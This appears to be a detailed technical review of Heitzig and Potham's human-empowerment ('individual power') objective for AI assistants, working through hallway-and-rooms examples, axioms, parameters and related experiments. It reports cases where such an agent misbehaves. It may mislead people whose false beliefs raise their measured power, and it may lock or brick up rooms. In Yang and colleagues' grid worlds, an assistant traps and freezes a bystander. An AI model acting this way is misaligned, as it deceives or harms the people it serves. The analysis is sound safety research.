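When several paths lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham use the same formula but reinterpret a goal as a particular course of events, which brings back some double counting. Du and colleagues' robot left door D shut because it led to the same place as door C. If the model has a separate state for standing in each doorway, Heitzig and Potham's formula counts the room behind the doors once for each route, so a robot using it has a reason to open both.

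Someone with no choices can also have a good deal of power under this formula. In these models, every time step brings a state that has not occurred before, so a person shut in a room for ten steps attains 11 goals, one for being there now and one for each later step. That comes to about 3.5 bits of power.

This removes the dependence on labels, but the count still depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. If the model tracks four positions in the music room and treats the study and the workshop as one state each, *N* is 5 for the left door and 3 for the right, and the robot makes the same mistake as before. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), gives a similar warning about decisions under uncertainty. The number of states that lead to an outcome may be the result of an arbitrary subdivision, so there can be good reason to ignore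 it. The proposal is also open to the objection in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 footnote, since its goals are single states again.

Moving the choice into the world model may still be an improvement. A world model has to predict what happens, which gives designers some basis for deciding which details to keep, and a piano company would find the model harder to influence. But some details that matter for prediction may not matter to anyone in the house, and people may care about details that barely affect what happens next, such as whether a frame on the wall holds a family photograph or a blank sheet. A model learned from sensor data would probably also have more states wherever there were more sensors. The 2026 paper lists the model's level of detail among the things that could go wrong.

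### Giving some goals more weight

Even a list without duplicates gives every goal the same weight. It would include trivial goals, such as having the study lamp point north, and harmful ones, such as having a neighbour locked in the workshop. It could also include goals that nobody has ever had.

There is an argument for counting goals that a person doesn't have now. Barberà and colleagues, like Kreps, point out that preferences can change, and they add that a favourite option could become unavailable. That is a good reason to keep the study accessible to someone who currently uses only the kitchen. It doesn't justify counting goals about which way the lamp points, because nobody is likely to come to care about that.

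One reply is to restrict the list. Bervoets and Gravel describe an approach, also from Pattanaik and Xu, that counts only the options that come out best under at least one of the preferences a reasonable person might have. A broom cupboard would then count only if some reasonable person would choose it over the other rooms available. But somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and philosophers who have tried to list the basic human capabilities have found it hard to agree.

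A less drastic option is to keep all the goals and weight them. In a supplement to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham try this in a model where a goal fixes some number of yes-or-no features of the world, and a person can pay to have each feature set the way they want. They give a goal that fixes *k* features a weight of 1/*k*, assuming that people are more likely to have less specific goals. A robot dividing money between two people still splits it equally, even if the weights favour specific goals instead. This is reassuring for that one decision, but both people in the model have the same goals and weights.

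This simple weight also does little to stop specific goals from dominating. With ten features, the model has 10 goals that fix one feature and 252 that fix five. After weighting, the one-feature goals still count for 10 in total and the five-feature goals for about 50.

Treating the weights as probabilities works better. Suppose the designer sees a 20% chance that the person will want the music room, and 30% each for the study and the workshop. Describing the music room in four ways only divides the 20% into four parts, so the left door gets 0.2 and the right door 0.6 however many descriptions there are. This is probably the best answer to the counting problem, but it requires an estimate of what people want, which a goal-agnostic robot was not supposed to need.

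In Heitzig and Potham's middle ground with assistance games, the robot updates these probabilities as it watches the person. In the original hallway, it might begin with a probability of 1/4 for each room, and then see the person step towards the locked door. If people who want a back room do this 80% of the time and people who want an open room do it 20% of the time, the probability that the person wants a back room rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The step raises the value of unlocking the door from 1 bit to 2.3 bits, so the robot has more reason to hurry.

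The same update weakens the protection for everything else. Suppose the robot can open the back rooms only by bricking up the kitchen and the lounge. With equal weights, it gains nothing by doing this. After the person takes one step towards the door, the back rooms have a weight of 0.8 and the open ones 0.2, so the robot starts bricking up the kitchen and the lounge. If the person was only going to look at a picture next to the door, they lose two rooms they could already use in exchange for rooms they weren't trying to enter.

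Updating can also make an existing lack of power look like a lack of interest. Someone who has been locked out of the study for years may have stopped trying the handle. If the robot's human behaviour model predicts that a person who wanted the study would keep trying, the robot will lower the study's weight and have less reason to unlock it. A better model would account for people giving up on doors that never open, but then not trying the handle would be very weak evidence about whether the person wants the study, and the weights would change little.

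Heitzig and Potham's proposal includes an adjustable rate of unlearning, which would limit both problems. For example, the robot could average its current estimate with the original weights. With four rooms that started with equal weights, no room's weight would then fall below 1/8, however long the person stayed away from it. That minimum is half of the room's original weight, so a room to which the designer gave too little weight would still have too little protection.

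## Estimating what a person can attain

The attainment capability, *C*, is the probability that a person would attain a possible goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay.

### Working backwards from the goal

Heitzig and Potham calculate *C* for a given goal as follows:

- In a state that belongs to the goal, *C* = 1.
- In a state where the modelled future ends without the goal, *C* = 0.
- In any other state *s*, *C*(*s*) = *γ_h* × average over *s′* of *C*(*s′*).

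*γ_h* is the person's discount factor and *s′* is the next state. The average weights each next state by its probability, given the robot's policy, how the person would act with this goal, and how other people act on average over all their possible goals.

Suppose the person wants to reach the study and never takes a wrong turn, *γ_h* is 0.99, and the robot is about to turn a key that works 95% of the time. In the study, *C* is 1. In the hallway with the door open, it is 0.99. In the hallway with the door still locked, it is 0.99 × (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0) = 0.93, which is the 95% chance of success discounted for two steps. If the robot's policy were never to use the key, *C* there would be 0, so the robot's estimate of what the person can do depends on its own plans.

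The formula handles goals that a person attains by reaching a particular state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend it to goals about a whole course of events, such as "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" or "never enter the room". They discount success by the time that passes before it is guaranteed. Success at "never enter the room" is guaranteed only at the end of the modelled period, so over 100 steps with *γ_h* = 0.99, even someone certain to stay out has a capability of only 0.37. Discounting therefore makes preventing something count for much less than quickly bringing something about. They also allow *γ_h* = 1, which removes the difference.

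### What the axioms settle and what they leave open

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from six axioms:

- C1: *C* depends only on how probable each course of events is, given everyone's policies.
- C2: *C* is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal.
- C3: *C* is 1 when the person has attained the goal and less than 1 before that, because a goal can stop mattering while the person is on the way to it.
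- C4: Before the goal or the end, *C* depends only on the possible values of *C* one step later and their probabilities.
- C5: This dependence is continuous, and better prospects always give a higher *C*.
- C6: If two situations share a possible outcome with the same probability, that outcome doesn't affect which situation has the higher *C*.

Under C4, the next step is like a lottery whose prizes are capabilities. With C5 and C6, this lottery meets the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result in decision theory about ranking lotteries. It follows that, before the goal or the end, *C*(*s*) = *F*(average of *f*(*C*(*s′*))), where *f* and *F* are continuous, increasing functions (Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper). The axioms also require *F*(*f*(0)) = 0 and *F*(*f*(1)) < 1.

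The axioms don't fully determine *f* and *F*. Heitzig and Potham considered adding stricter ones, but found some hard to defend and others too complicated to state. They call it more honest to choose pragmatically and use the simplest functions that work, so *f* leaves its input unchanged and *F* multiplies its input by *γ_h*. Reading *C* as a discounted probability depends on this choice.

Other choices satisfy the same axioms. For example, *f* could square the capability, and *F* could take the square root and then multiply by *γ_h*. A 25% chance of getting into the study at the next step would then count as 0.5 before discounting. Individual power raises each capability to the power *ζ*, so *ζ* = 2 would cancel this change by turning the 0.5 back into 0.25. But the robot would then just add up probabilities, and two goals with a 50% chance each would count as much as one certain goal.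 Heitzig and Potham want *ζ* to favor reliable goals, and it does so as intended only if *C* is already a probability.

### A model of how people choose

The formula requires a prediction of what a person with a given goal would do. Heitzig and Potham's examples mostly use Boltzmann choice, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power *β_h* × *value*, where the value is the person's estimate of their chance of attaining the goal after that action. At *β_h* = 0 the person chooses at random, and as *β_h* grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

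Suppose *β_h* is 2, the room the person wants has a value of 1 and every other room has a value of 0. If we ignore discounting, the capability for each open room is:

- with two rooms open, *e*² / (*e*² + 1) = 0.88
- with four rooms open, *e*² / (*e*² + 3) = 0.71

Unlocking the door raises the person's capability for the study and the workshop from 0 to 0.71. It also lowers their capability for the kitchen and the lounge from 0.88 to 0.71, because they can now walk into more wrong rooms. An agent that uses the measure may therefore prefer to offer people a limited number of options.

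Mistakes add up over longer plans. Suppose the study is at the end of a corridor with five forks, and a wrong turn at any of them ends the attempt. With *β_h* = 2, the person's capability is only 0.34. If they had an 88% chance of turning the right way at every fork, it would be 0.53. Their capability is lower because Boltzmann choice depends on how far apart the values are. The right turn is worth 1 at the last fork but only 0.48 at the first, since the person may still go wrong later. Under the model, they therefore have only a 72% chance of getting the first fork right. Some people probably do take less care when success is far away or doubtful, but the axioms don't require this.

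In 2025, Heitzig and Potham also considered a rule that uses the ratio between values instead of the difference. Under that rule, halving every value changes nothing. However, the person would never choose an action with a value of 0, so a person in the hallway would never walk into the wrong room.

The 2026 appendix adds two things to Boltzmann choice, one of which is habit, meaning that the person follows a default policy some of the time. If all four rooms are open and the person goes to the kitchen out of habit 30% of the time, their capability for the study falls from 0.71 to 0.50 and their capability for the kitchen rises to 0.80. The default policy can also contain social norms that the person follows without thinking.

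The other addition is what the person believes about other people. Where nearly everyone drives on the right, a driver expects others to do so and so keeps right too. The robot doesn't assume that these beliefs are correct. If Ana wrongly believes that Ben is always in the workshop, she won't go there, so her capability for using it is low even though the door is open. The robot can then raise her capability by telling her the truth. In other cases, a false belief raises people's capabilities, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent might then mislead those people.

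*β_h* can also vary from state to state, for example because a person is tired or the hallway is dark. If a robot's model accounts for this, the robot has a reason to turn on the light.

### Assuming that people expect the worst

People also have expectations about the robot. Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that people judge each of their own actions as if the robot would respond with the worst action it hasn't ruled out.

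Suppose the door is locked and the person can walk into the kitchen, walk into the lounge or wait at the door. The robot will always open the door for someone who waits, but a person who wants to reach the study gives waiting a value of 0 because the robot could leave the door shut. All three actions have the same value, so the person chooses at random and waits one time in three. The robot estimates their capability for the study as 0.33. If the robot makes a binding promise to open the door, waiting has a value of 1, and with *β_h* = 2 the capability rises to 0.79.

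Heitzig and Potham write that they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. In the model, someone who has watched the robot open the door every day for a year still expects it to stay shut. The assumption gives the robot a reason to commit in advance, without guessing anyone's goal. Ruling out an action can never make the worst remaining action worse, so a promise never lowers a person's estimate of their chances. If people instead expected the average of the robot's possible actions, a promise that ruled out a helpful action could lower that estimate.

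Assuming that people always expect the worst from the robot also simplifies the calculation. People's behaviour depends on what they expect from the robot, and the robot's best policy depends on their behaviour. If their expectations are fixed, the robot can work out their behaviour before choosing its policy.

The pessimism isn't necessary even in the paper's example, though. A person wants the robot to do one of two tasks and has two unlabelled buttons. Both buttons have a value of 0 if the person expects the worst, and 0.5 if they expect either task with equal probability. In both cases the buttons are equally good and the person chooses at random, so the robot has the same reason to label them.

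The 2026 version drops the worst-case assumption. The designer supplies a complete model of how people act given their goals, in which people can adapt to what the robot has done so far. To show that promises are still worthwhile, Heitzig and Potham assume only that people give some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out, and none to the actions it has ruled out. If the person at the locked door thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot will open it, their capability for the study is 0.58, so a promise still helps, but by less. This is more realistic, but the designer now has to know what people believe about the robot.

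### When the equations have more than one solution

A person's best action now can depend on what they will do later, and in a world with loops this can give several consistent answers. The 2025 supplement gives an example with two states and *γ_h* = 0.99. In the first state, a person can stay and earn a point at each step, or leave for the second, which has no points and no way back. Staying is better, but how much better depends on how likely the person is to keep staying.

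Heitzig and Potham report up to three solutions for the probability of staying, which at *β_h* = 0.275 are 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72. The equations they state actually give 0.73, 0.85 and almost 1. These equations have three solutions when *β_h* is between roughly 0.07 and 0.29, rather than the reported 0.20 and 0.78. Heitzig and Potham are right that there can be three solutions, and the solutions differ greatly. With the corrected numbers, the person can expect a total of 2.6, 5.4 or nearly 100 points.

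Under the 2026 rule, a person attains a goal only once. This rules out the example but does not solve the problem. Suppose the study door sticks, so that each push has a 5% chance of opening it, and the person can either push again or give up for good. With *β_h* = 6 and no discounting, their capability for the study can be 0.12, 0.41 or 0.93. A push has a higher value if the person is likely to keep pushing, and they are more likely to keep pushing if a push has a higher value, so both persisting and giving up soon are self-consistent.

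A program that repeatedly updates its estimate will settle on one of these answers without any sign that others exist. If it starts from 0 it ends at 0.12, and if it starts from 1 it ends at 0.93. Two robots with the same world model could therefore produce estimates for the same person that differ by a factor of about eight. Heitzig and Potham hoped to single out one solution by starting at *β_h* = 0, where there is only one, and following it as *β_h* gradually increases. In their example, that solution rises to about 0.79 and then disappears at *β_h* = 0.29, leaving only the one near 1, so the estimate jumps.

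The 2026 paper avoids the problem by assuming a world without loops, so the robot can calculate backwards from the end and get a single answer. Any world can take this form if its states record the time and the model ends at some point. But this also determines which of the three answers the robot gets. If the person can push at most 100 times, the calculation gives 0.12, the lowest. On the last try a push is worth only 0.05, so the person often doesn't bother, which makes the push before it worth less too, and so on back to the start.

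### If the behaviour model is wrong

A robot that overestimates people's accuracy will also overestimate their power. Suppose *β_h* is 2 but the robot assumes it is 5. The table shows the person's capability for one goal in three of the situations above.

| Situation | Actual, *β_h* = 2 | Robot's estimate, *β_h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two open rooms | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Four open rooms | 0.71 | 0.98 |
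| Corridor with five forks | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The error is largest where choosing is hardest, so the robot will be too willing to arrange things in complicated ways. It will also undervalue making choices easier. If clear signs doubled *β_h*, they would raise the person's actual capability with four open rooms from 0.71 to 0.95. The robot would estimate an increase from only 0.98 to 1.00, so it would probably do something else.

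Designers have little basis for choosing *β_h*. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested values between about 3 and 7, based on people making mistakes 0.1% to 5% of the time. That conversion is right for a choice between two options, but with four rooms, a *β_h* of 3 means a mistake 13% of the time, and with a hundred rooms, 83%. Heitzig and Potham also suggested averaging over several possible values of *β_h*, which is better than using one best guess. If 2 and 5 are equally likely, the average capability with four open rooms is 0.85, whereas the midpoint, 3.5, gives 0.92.

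A robot may not be able to estimate a person's accuracy parameter, *β_h*, just by watching them. Suppose a person goes to the kitchen 88% of the time and to the lounge 12% of the time. They may always want the kitchen and have a *β_h* of 2, or they may choose perfectly and sometimes want the lounge. The robot can't tell a mistake from a different goal unless it knows the goal. Heitzig and Potham argue against guessing goals partly because goals are hard to identify from behaviour, but the accuracy parameter that their own measure needs is hard to identify for the same reason.

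Heitzig and Potham consider wishful thinking especially likely in the behaviour model. For example, if developers selected robots for high estimates of people's power, they would favour robots that predicted people would never make mistakes. Predictions can also change what people do. If the robot predicts that nobody will try the study door and therefore never fetches the key, people will learn not to try it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that their theorems apply to real people only as far as the behaviour model is accurate.

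### How well AI systems predict human choices

A language model could supply the behaviour model as well as the list of goals, but evidence on whether it would be accurate enough is mixed. In 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* titled "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments", cited in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). However, such experiments usually compare averages between groups, so a robot could correctly predict how much signs help the average visitor and still be wrong about the person in the hallway.

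*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether context affects language models' choices as it does people's. It gave 12 models a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and described the purchase as either a treat or a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was a treat. The average model chose it more than twice as often for a treat as for a routine replacement.

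They then varied prices and quality to see what lay behind these choices. The theory of human choice they used predicts that people buying a treat will care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% showed the opposite of both. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. The comparison depends on the theory being right about people, and a model that chooses differently from people might still predict them well. But the result is a reason to be cautious about using a language model as a stand-in for a person. The model may match people's choices in familiar situations and still be wrong about what they will do when something changes, and the robot needs the estimate to decide what to change.

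Language models may be especially weak at predicting how people learn. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) and *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) both report that language models learn differently from people. If a robot has just unlocked a door, for example, the person's capability depends on how soon they notice. The second paper also cites one called "Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are". If that is true of the model a robot relies on, the robot will overestimate people's power, which is the more dangerous error.

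A more direct test would be to assign people goals and count how many succeed. If 71 out of a hundred visitors find the study when asked to, their average capability for that goal is about 0.71, ignoring delay, and nobody has to guess what they wanted. The test can cover only a few of the possible goals, but it would show whether the robot's *β_h* is roughly right.

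## Combining many goals into one person's power

Once the robot has an attainment capability for every possible goal, it still has to turn them into one number. If all four rooms are open and the person's *β_h* is 2, it has four capabilities of 0.71. Heitzig and Potham combine them into individual power as follows:

*I* = log₂ [sum over *g* of *C*(*g*)^*ζ*]

With the reliability preference *ζ* set to 2, each room contributes 0.71² = 0.51, the sum is 2.02, and the person has 1.02 bits of power. Someone who never made mistakes would have a sum of 4, or 2 bits. The sum is an effective number of goals, so four rooms that this person reaches 71% of the time count about as much as two rooms they always reach.

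In 2025, Heitzig and Potham simply chose this formula, and they called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". In 2026 they derived it from seven axioms.

### From the axioms to the formula

The first four axioms lead to a sum:

- I1: Power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, whichever goals they are.
- I2: Power is continuous and rises whenever any capability rises.
- I3: If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives the person more power.
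- I4: Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.

Suppose the robot can improve access to either the lounge or the study without affecting the kitchen. By I3, it can ignore the kitchen when it compares the two. Because the same holds for every goal, each goal must contribute separately. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then gives *I* = *F*(sum of *f*(*C*)), where *f* and *F* are continuous, increasing functions. I1 makes *f* the same for every goal, and I4 makes *f*(0) = 0.

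Under the fifth axiom, I5 (reliability preference), power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose the person's capability is 0.7 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the study, and the robot can change these to 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs add up to 1, so *f* has to be convex (curve upwards) for the second pair to score higher. Squaring does this, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

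Many functions curve upwards, but I6 rules out most of them. It requires that a delay that shrinks all capabilities by the same factor never changes which situation gives more power. The convex function *f*(*C*) = 2^*C* − 1 fails this requirement. One certain goal scores 1, and two goals with a capability of 0.58 each score 0.99 in total, so the certain goal gives more power. After a delay that halves every capability, the single goal scores 0.41 and the other two score 0.45 in total, so the order reverses. Only positive powers, negative powers and logarithms avoid such reversals. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined at *C* = 0, and unattainable goals are common, so *f* must be a positive power. A positive power is convex only if its exponent is above 1, so *ζ* > 1.

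I7 determines *F*. If two situations don't affect each other, the person's power in both together should be the sum of their power in each. Someone who can choose one of two rooms and, separately, one of two radio stations has 2 × 2 = 4 combined goals, such as "in the study with the news on", and should have 1 + 1 = 2 bits of power. The logarithm is the function that turns products into sums, and base 2 only sets the unit.

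If there is only one person and the robot knows the outcome of each of its actions, the logarithm doesn't affect its choice, because a larger sum always has a larger logarithm. The logarithm matters when the robot has to weigh this person's gain against someone else's loss.

### The hallway in bits

With the door locked, the person has a capability of 0.88 for each of the two open rooms. At *ζ* = 2, this gives a power of 0.63 bits. Unlocking the door raises it to 1.02 bits, a gain of 0.38. A person who never walks into a wrong room would gain 1 bit, from 1 to 2.

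These figures count only the rooms where the person might end up. The coverage condition also requires a goal for standing in the hallway, which would add 1 to every sum. Power would then be 1.35 bits with the door locked and 1.60 bits with it unlocked, so the key would add about a quarter of a bit.

Without coverage, power can be negative. If the person wanders into one of the four rooms at random, each capability is 0.25, the sum of the squares is 0.25, and the person's power is −2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deliberately drop coverage and don't count goals that the person has attained at the start. In their version, someone who can't attain any goal has power of minus infinity.

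Coverage also conflicts with the derivation. I6 compares situations in which a delay has lowered every capability below 1, but under strict coverage the person has always attained something, so one capability is always exactly 1. I6 therefore never applies, and nothing forces *f* to be a power function. The proof by Heitzig and Potham works with a weaker condition, that at least one goal has a capability above 0. This is enough to derive the formula, but it doesn't prevent power from being negative.

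The proof of additivity multiplies the capabilities for two separate goals to get the capability for attaining both. If the person attains both at the same moment, this applies the discount twice. At *γ_h* = 0.99 and *ζ* = 2, the resulting error is only 0.03 bits for goals one step away, but it grows with the delay.

The other, larger problem concerns people who make mistakes. With *β_h* = 2, choosing between two rooms gives 0.63 bits and choosing between two radio stations gives another 0.63, for a total of 1.27 bits before rounding. But if the person makes both choices in one decision, they face four combinations, as in the hallway with four open rooms, and have only 1.02 bits. I7 avoids this case by assuming that the person's behaviour in one situation is independent of the other. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham claimed additivity only in the limit of full rationality, which is easier to defend.

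I3 and I4 are more restrictive than they look. I3 implies that improving access to the study is worth the same whether the person's other options are excellent or terrible, so a good backup can't count for more when the first choice is poor. I4 implies that someone who can enter two rooms out of a hundred has as much power as someone who can enter two out of four. Adding an impossible goal to the list therefore doesn't lower a person's power, but the measure also doesn't reflect how many goals are out of their reach.

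### Should reliable goals count for more?

Axiom I5 is the most contestable. Heitzig and Potham support it with an example, which we adapt here to the house. A person has two buttons. In one version, the first button always takes them to the kitchen and the second always takes them to the lounge. In the other, the first takes them to the kitchen or the lounge depending on a coin toss, and the second takes them to the study or the workshop in the same way.

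The first version gives the person two certain outcomes, so they have 1 bit whatever *ζ* is. In the second, whichever of the four rooms they want, they have a 50% chance of getting it. At *ζ* = 1 the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is also 1 bit. At *ζ* = 2 it is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham think a choice between certain outcomes clearly gives more power than a choice between coin tosses, and they want the robot to have a reason to reduce uncertainty.

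This has some merit, since people can build plans on outcomes they can be sure of. However, someone equally likely to want any of the four rooms gets the one they want half the time in both versions. The versions differ in who succeeds. With the reliable buttons, a person who wants the kitchen always gets it and a person who wants the study never does, whereas the coin tosses give both an even chance. If the robot doesn't know which room the person wants, the reliable buttons are far from obviously better.

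Economists who study inequality usually assume that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one makes things better. This is the Pigou–Dalton principle, and Heitzig and Potham call I5, which reverses it, its "dual". They apply the ordinary principle to different people's power and the reversed one to a single person's goals. As a result, a robot gives up on goals that are hard to attain to make easy ones more certain, which disadvantages people whose goals are hard.

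It can also give the robot a reason to take choices away. Suppose a person can enter either of two rooms and picks the one they want 70% of the time. At *ζ* = 2, the sum is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98. If the robot locks one room, the person always ends up in the other, and the sum is 1. The robot therefore slightly prefers to lock a room, although a person who is equally likely to want either would then get what they want 50% of the time instead of 70%. At *ζ* = 1, the robot would keep both rooms open for anyone who chose better than chance.

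### The case for *ζ* = 2

The axioms require *ζ* to be above 1 but don't say by how much. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. They consider a person who makes one choice, with outcomes that fall into *k* groups that don't overlap, each of them a goal. They then compare three cases:

- The person can bring about any of the goals for certain. Their power is log₂ *k*, and they control everything.
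- The same outcome happens whatever the person does. Their power is 0, and neither the person nor chance controls anything.
- Each goal has a probability of 1/*k* whatever the person does. Their power is (1 − *ζ*) × log₂ *k*, and chance controls everything.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a person's power should be as far below zero when the outcome is entirely random as it is above zero when the person has total control. Power in the random case must therefore be −log₂ *k*, which only *ζ* = 2 gives. With four rooms, the scale runs from −2 to 2 bits.

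This is a weak argument for a parameter that can determine whether a robot locks a door. The symmetry disappears under the coverage condition, which rules out negative power. It is also unclear why a robot's behaviour should depend on a symmetrical scale. The two cases without control are also more alike for the person than their positions on the scale imply. If the person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, being taken to the kitchen every time and being taken to a random room each give them the room they want one time in four.

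At *ζ* = 2, choosing between the coin-toss buttons gives the person 0 bits, the same as having no choice and always ending up in the kitchen. The robot therefore has no reason to provide the buttons, even though they double the person's chance of getting the room they want. At any higher *ζ*, it would prefer to send the person to the kitchen.

Heitzig and Potham's other two arguments for *ζ* = 2 are about mathematical convenience. This value simplifies a version of channel-capacity empowerment that they use for comparison, and it is closely related to collision entropy, which measures how unlikely two random draws are to match. If a person has no influence over which room they end up in, the sum of the squared capabilities is the probability that they would end up in the same room twice.

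If a person has a 71% chance of reaching the study and attempts are independent, the chance of reaching it twice in a row is 0.71² = 0.51. Setting *ζ* = 2 therefore weights each goal by the person's chance of attaining it twice in a row, and *ζ* = 3 by the chance of attaining it three times in a row. In the hallway, a robot with a *ζ* above about 3.2 would keep the door locked for someone with a *β_h* of 2, because the person would reach the two rooms already open less reliably, and that loss would outweigh the gain of two new rooms.

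Lower values of *ζ* still favour certainty, but less strongly. At *ζ* = 1.5, the coin-toss buttons are worth half a bit, which is less than two certain outcomes and more than no choice. The robot would lock one of two rooms only if the person picked the right one less than 63% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow *ζ* = 1, which gives up I5. They describe the parameter as a choice between breadth and peak capability, where small values favour many moderate capabilities and large values favour a few high ones. Described this way, *ζ* looks like a value judgement, and a designer should probably check how the robot behaves at several values before choosing one.

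### How individual power compares with channel-capacity empowerment

Individual power and channel-capacity empowerment both equal log₂ *k* bits for a person who never errs and has *k* options with certain results. Proposition 3 of the 2026 paper covers uncertain results, for a person who makes a single choice, never errs and has each final outcome as a separate goal. At *ζ* = 1, this person's individual power is at least as high as their channel-capacity empowerment.

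We can check this in the locked hallway where each action goes wrong one time in ten. The person has a capability of 0.9 for each room, so individual power is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of channel-capacity empowerment.

The proof compares the outcome probabilities under each action with a fixed reference distribution, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to the person's capability for it. Here the reference gives each room a probability of 0.5. Heading for the kitchen raises the kitchen's probability to 0.9, and no action makes any outcome more than 1.8 times as likely as in the reference. An observer who sees only the outcome therefore learns at most log₂ 1.8 bits about the action on average, however the person chooses.

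The same quantity appears in research on information security. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) measures how much an observation helps an attacker guess a secret, such as a password that affects the timing of someone's keystrokes. Its measure, "maximal leakage", is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. To compute it, we find the highest probability of each observation under any secret, add these probabilities up and take the logarithm. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives the same formula. If we replace secrets with actions and observations with outcomes, maximal leakage is individual power at *ζ* = 1 for an error-free person.

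Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage is never lower than mutual information, which supports Proposition 3 independently. They explain the gap by noting that channel capacity counts only what an observer could reconstruct reliably, whereas leakage counts any improvement in the odds of guessing correctly. Someone trying to get into the kitchen benefits from better odds even if they can't rely on getting in, so on this point individual power seems closer to what people mean by power.

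For *ζ* above 1, Heitzig and Potham compare individual power with a version of channel-capacity empowerment that subtracts noise:

highest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of [*I*(*A*; *S′*) − (*ζ* − 1) × *H*(*S′* | *A*)]

*I*(*A*; *S′*) is again the mutual information, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the next state once the action is known. In the noisy hallway these are 0.53 and 0.47 bits, so the result at *ζ* = 2 is 0.06 bits. Individual power is again higher, at log₂ (0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits.

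The inequality fails for people who make mistakes. Suppose the locked hallway has no noise and the person has a *β_h* of 2. Channel-capacity empowerment, which ignores errors in choosing, is still 1 bit, but individual power is 0.82 bits at *ζ* = 1 and 0.63 at *ζ* = 2. For plans with several steps, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, which does hold for people who err and for plans with several steps. High individual power guarantees a minimum level of channel-capacity empowerment, provided that the goals don't overlap and the person hasn't attained any of them at the start. This is because someone who often attains whatever they are pursuing must be able to influence what happens. For the person with four open rooms and a *β_h* of 2, individual power at *ζ* = 1 is 1.51 bits, which guarantees at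 least 0.68 bits of channel-capacity empowerment. The actual value is 2 bits, so the bound is quite loose.

High channel-capacity empowerment does not guarantee any level of individual power when some outcomes are irrelevant to every goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven switches unrelated to the goals, and three time steps. If the robot enables the switches and blocks the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight possibilities per step and 9 bits in total. If it enables the goals and freezes the switches, the person can attain one of four goals at any of three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised channel-capacity empowerment would therefore enable the switches, even though individual power would then be minus infinity, compared with 2 bits if it enabled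 the goals.

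## Combining the power of many people

A robot that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's, even when the two people aren't competing for anything. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, showed this in small grid worlds where an AI assistant tries to help a simulated user while a simulated bystander is present.

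### An assistant that blocks the hallway

The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square, and both can stand on it at once. They follow routes from a path-planning program, but they can't move boxes or walk through each other. The assistant doesn't know their goals. It learns by trial and error to increase a number that stands for the user's options.

Yang and colleagues tried four such numbers. The main one is related to channel-capacity empowerment. A program simulates many random continuations of each first move a person could make, records where the person ends up, and calculates how much the final position reveals about the first move. The other three measure how spread out the final positions are, how many different ones occur, and how unpredictable they are. Yang and colleagues also calculated the main number for the bystander and compared the result with what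 happened under an assistant with a random objective.

In the first grid, the user starts in a corner, trapped by boxes, and the assistant can push or pull any box next to it. It learns to push one box to the right, which increases the user's options but shuts the bystander in a hallway, and it never pulls the box back. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside.

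A weaker assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant that had no body and could move any box from a distance also disempowered the bystander. In the fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more often as training went on, probably because a moving bystander gets in the user's way. The bystander's losses were statistically significant in all four grids and for all four numbers.

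Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant that maximised the main number disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box across. These variations are weaker evidence than 110 separately designed layouts would be, because they all have the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The assistant can't see the goals, so moving them changes little except where the two people walk. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The experiments show how easily an assistant can learn to disempower a bystander, but not how often this would happen in real homes or hospitals.

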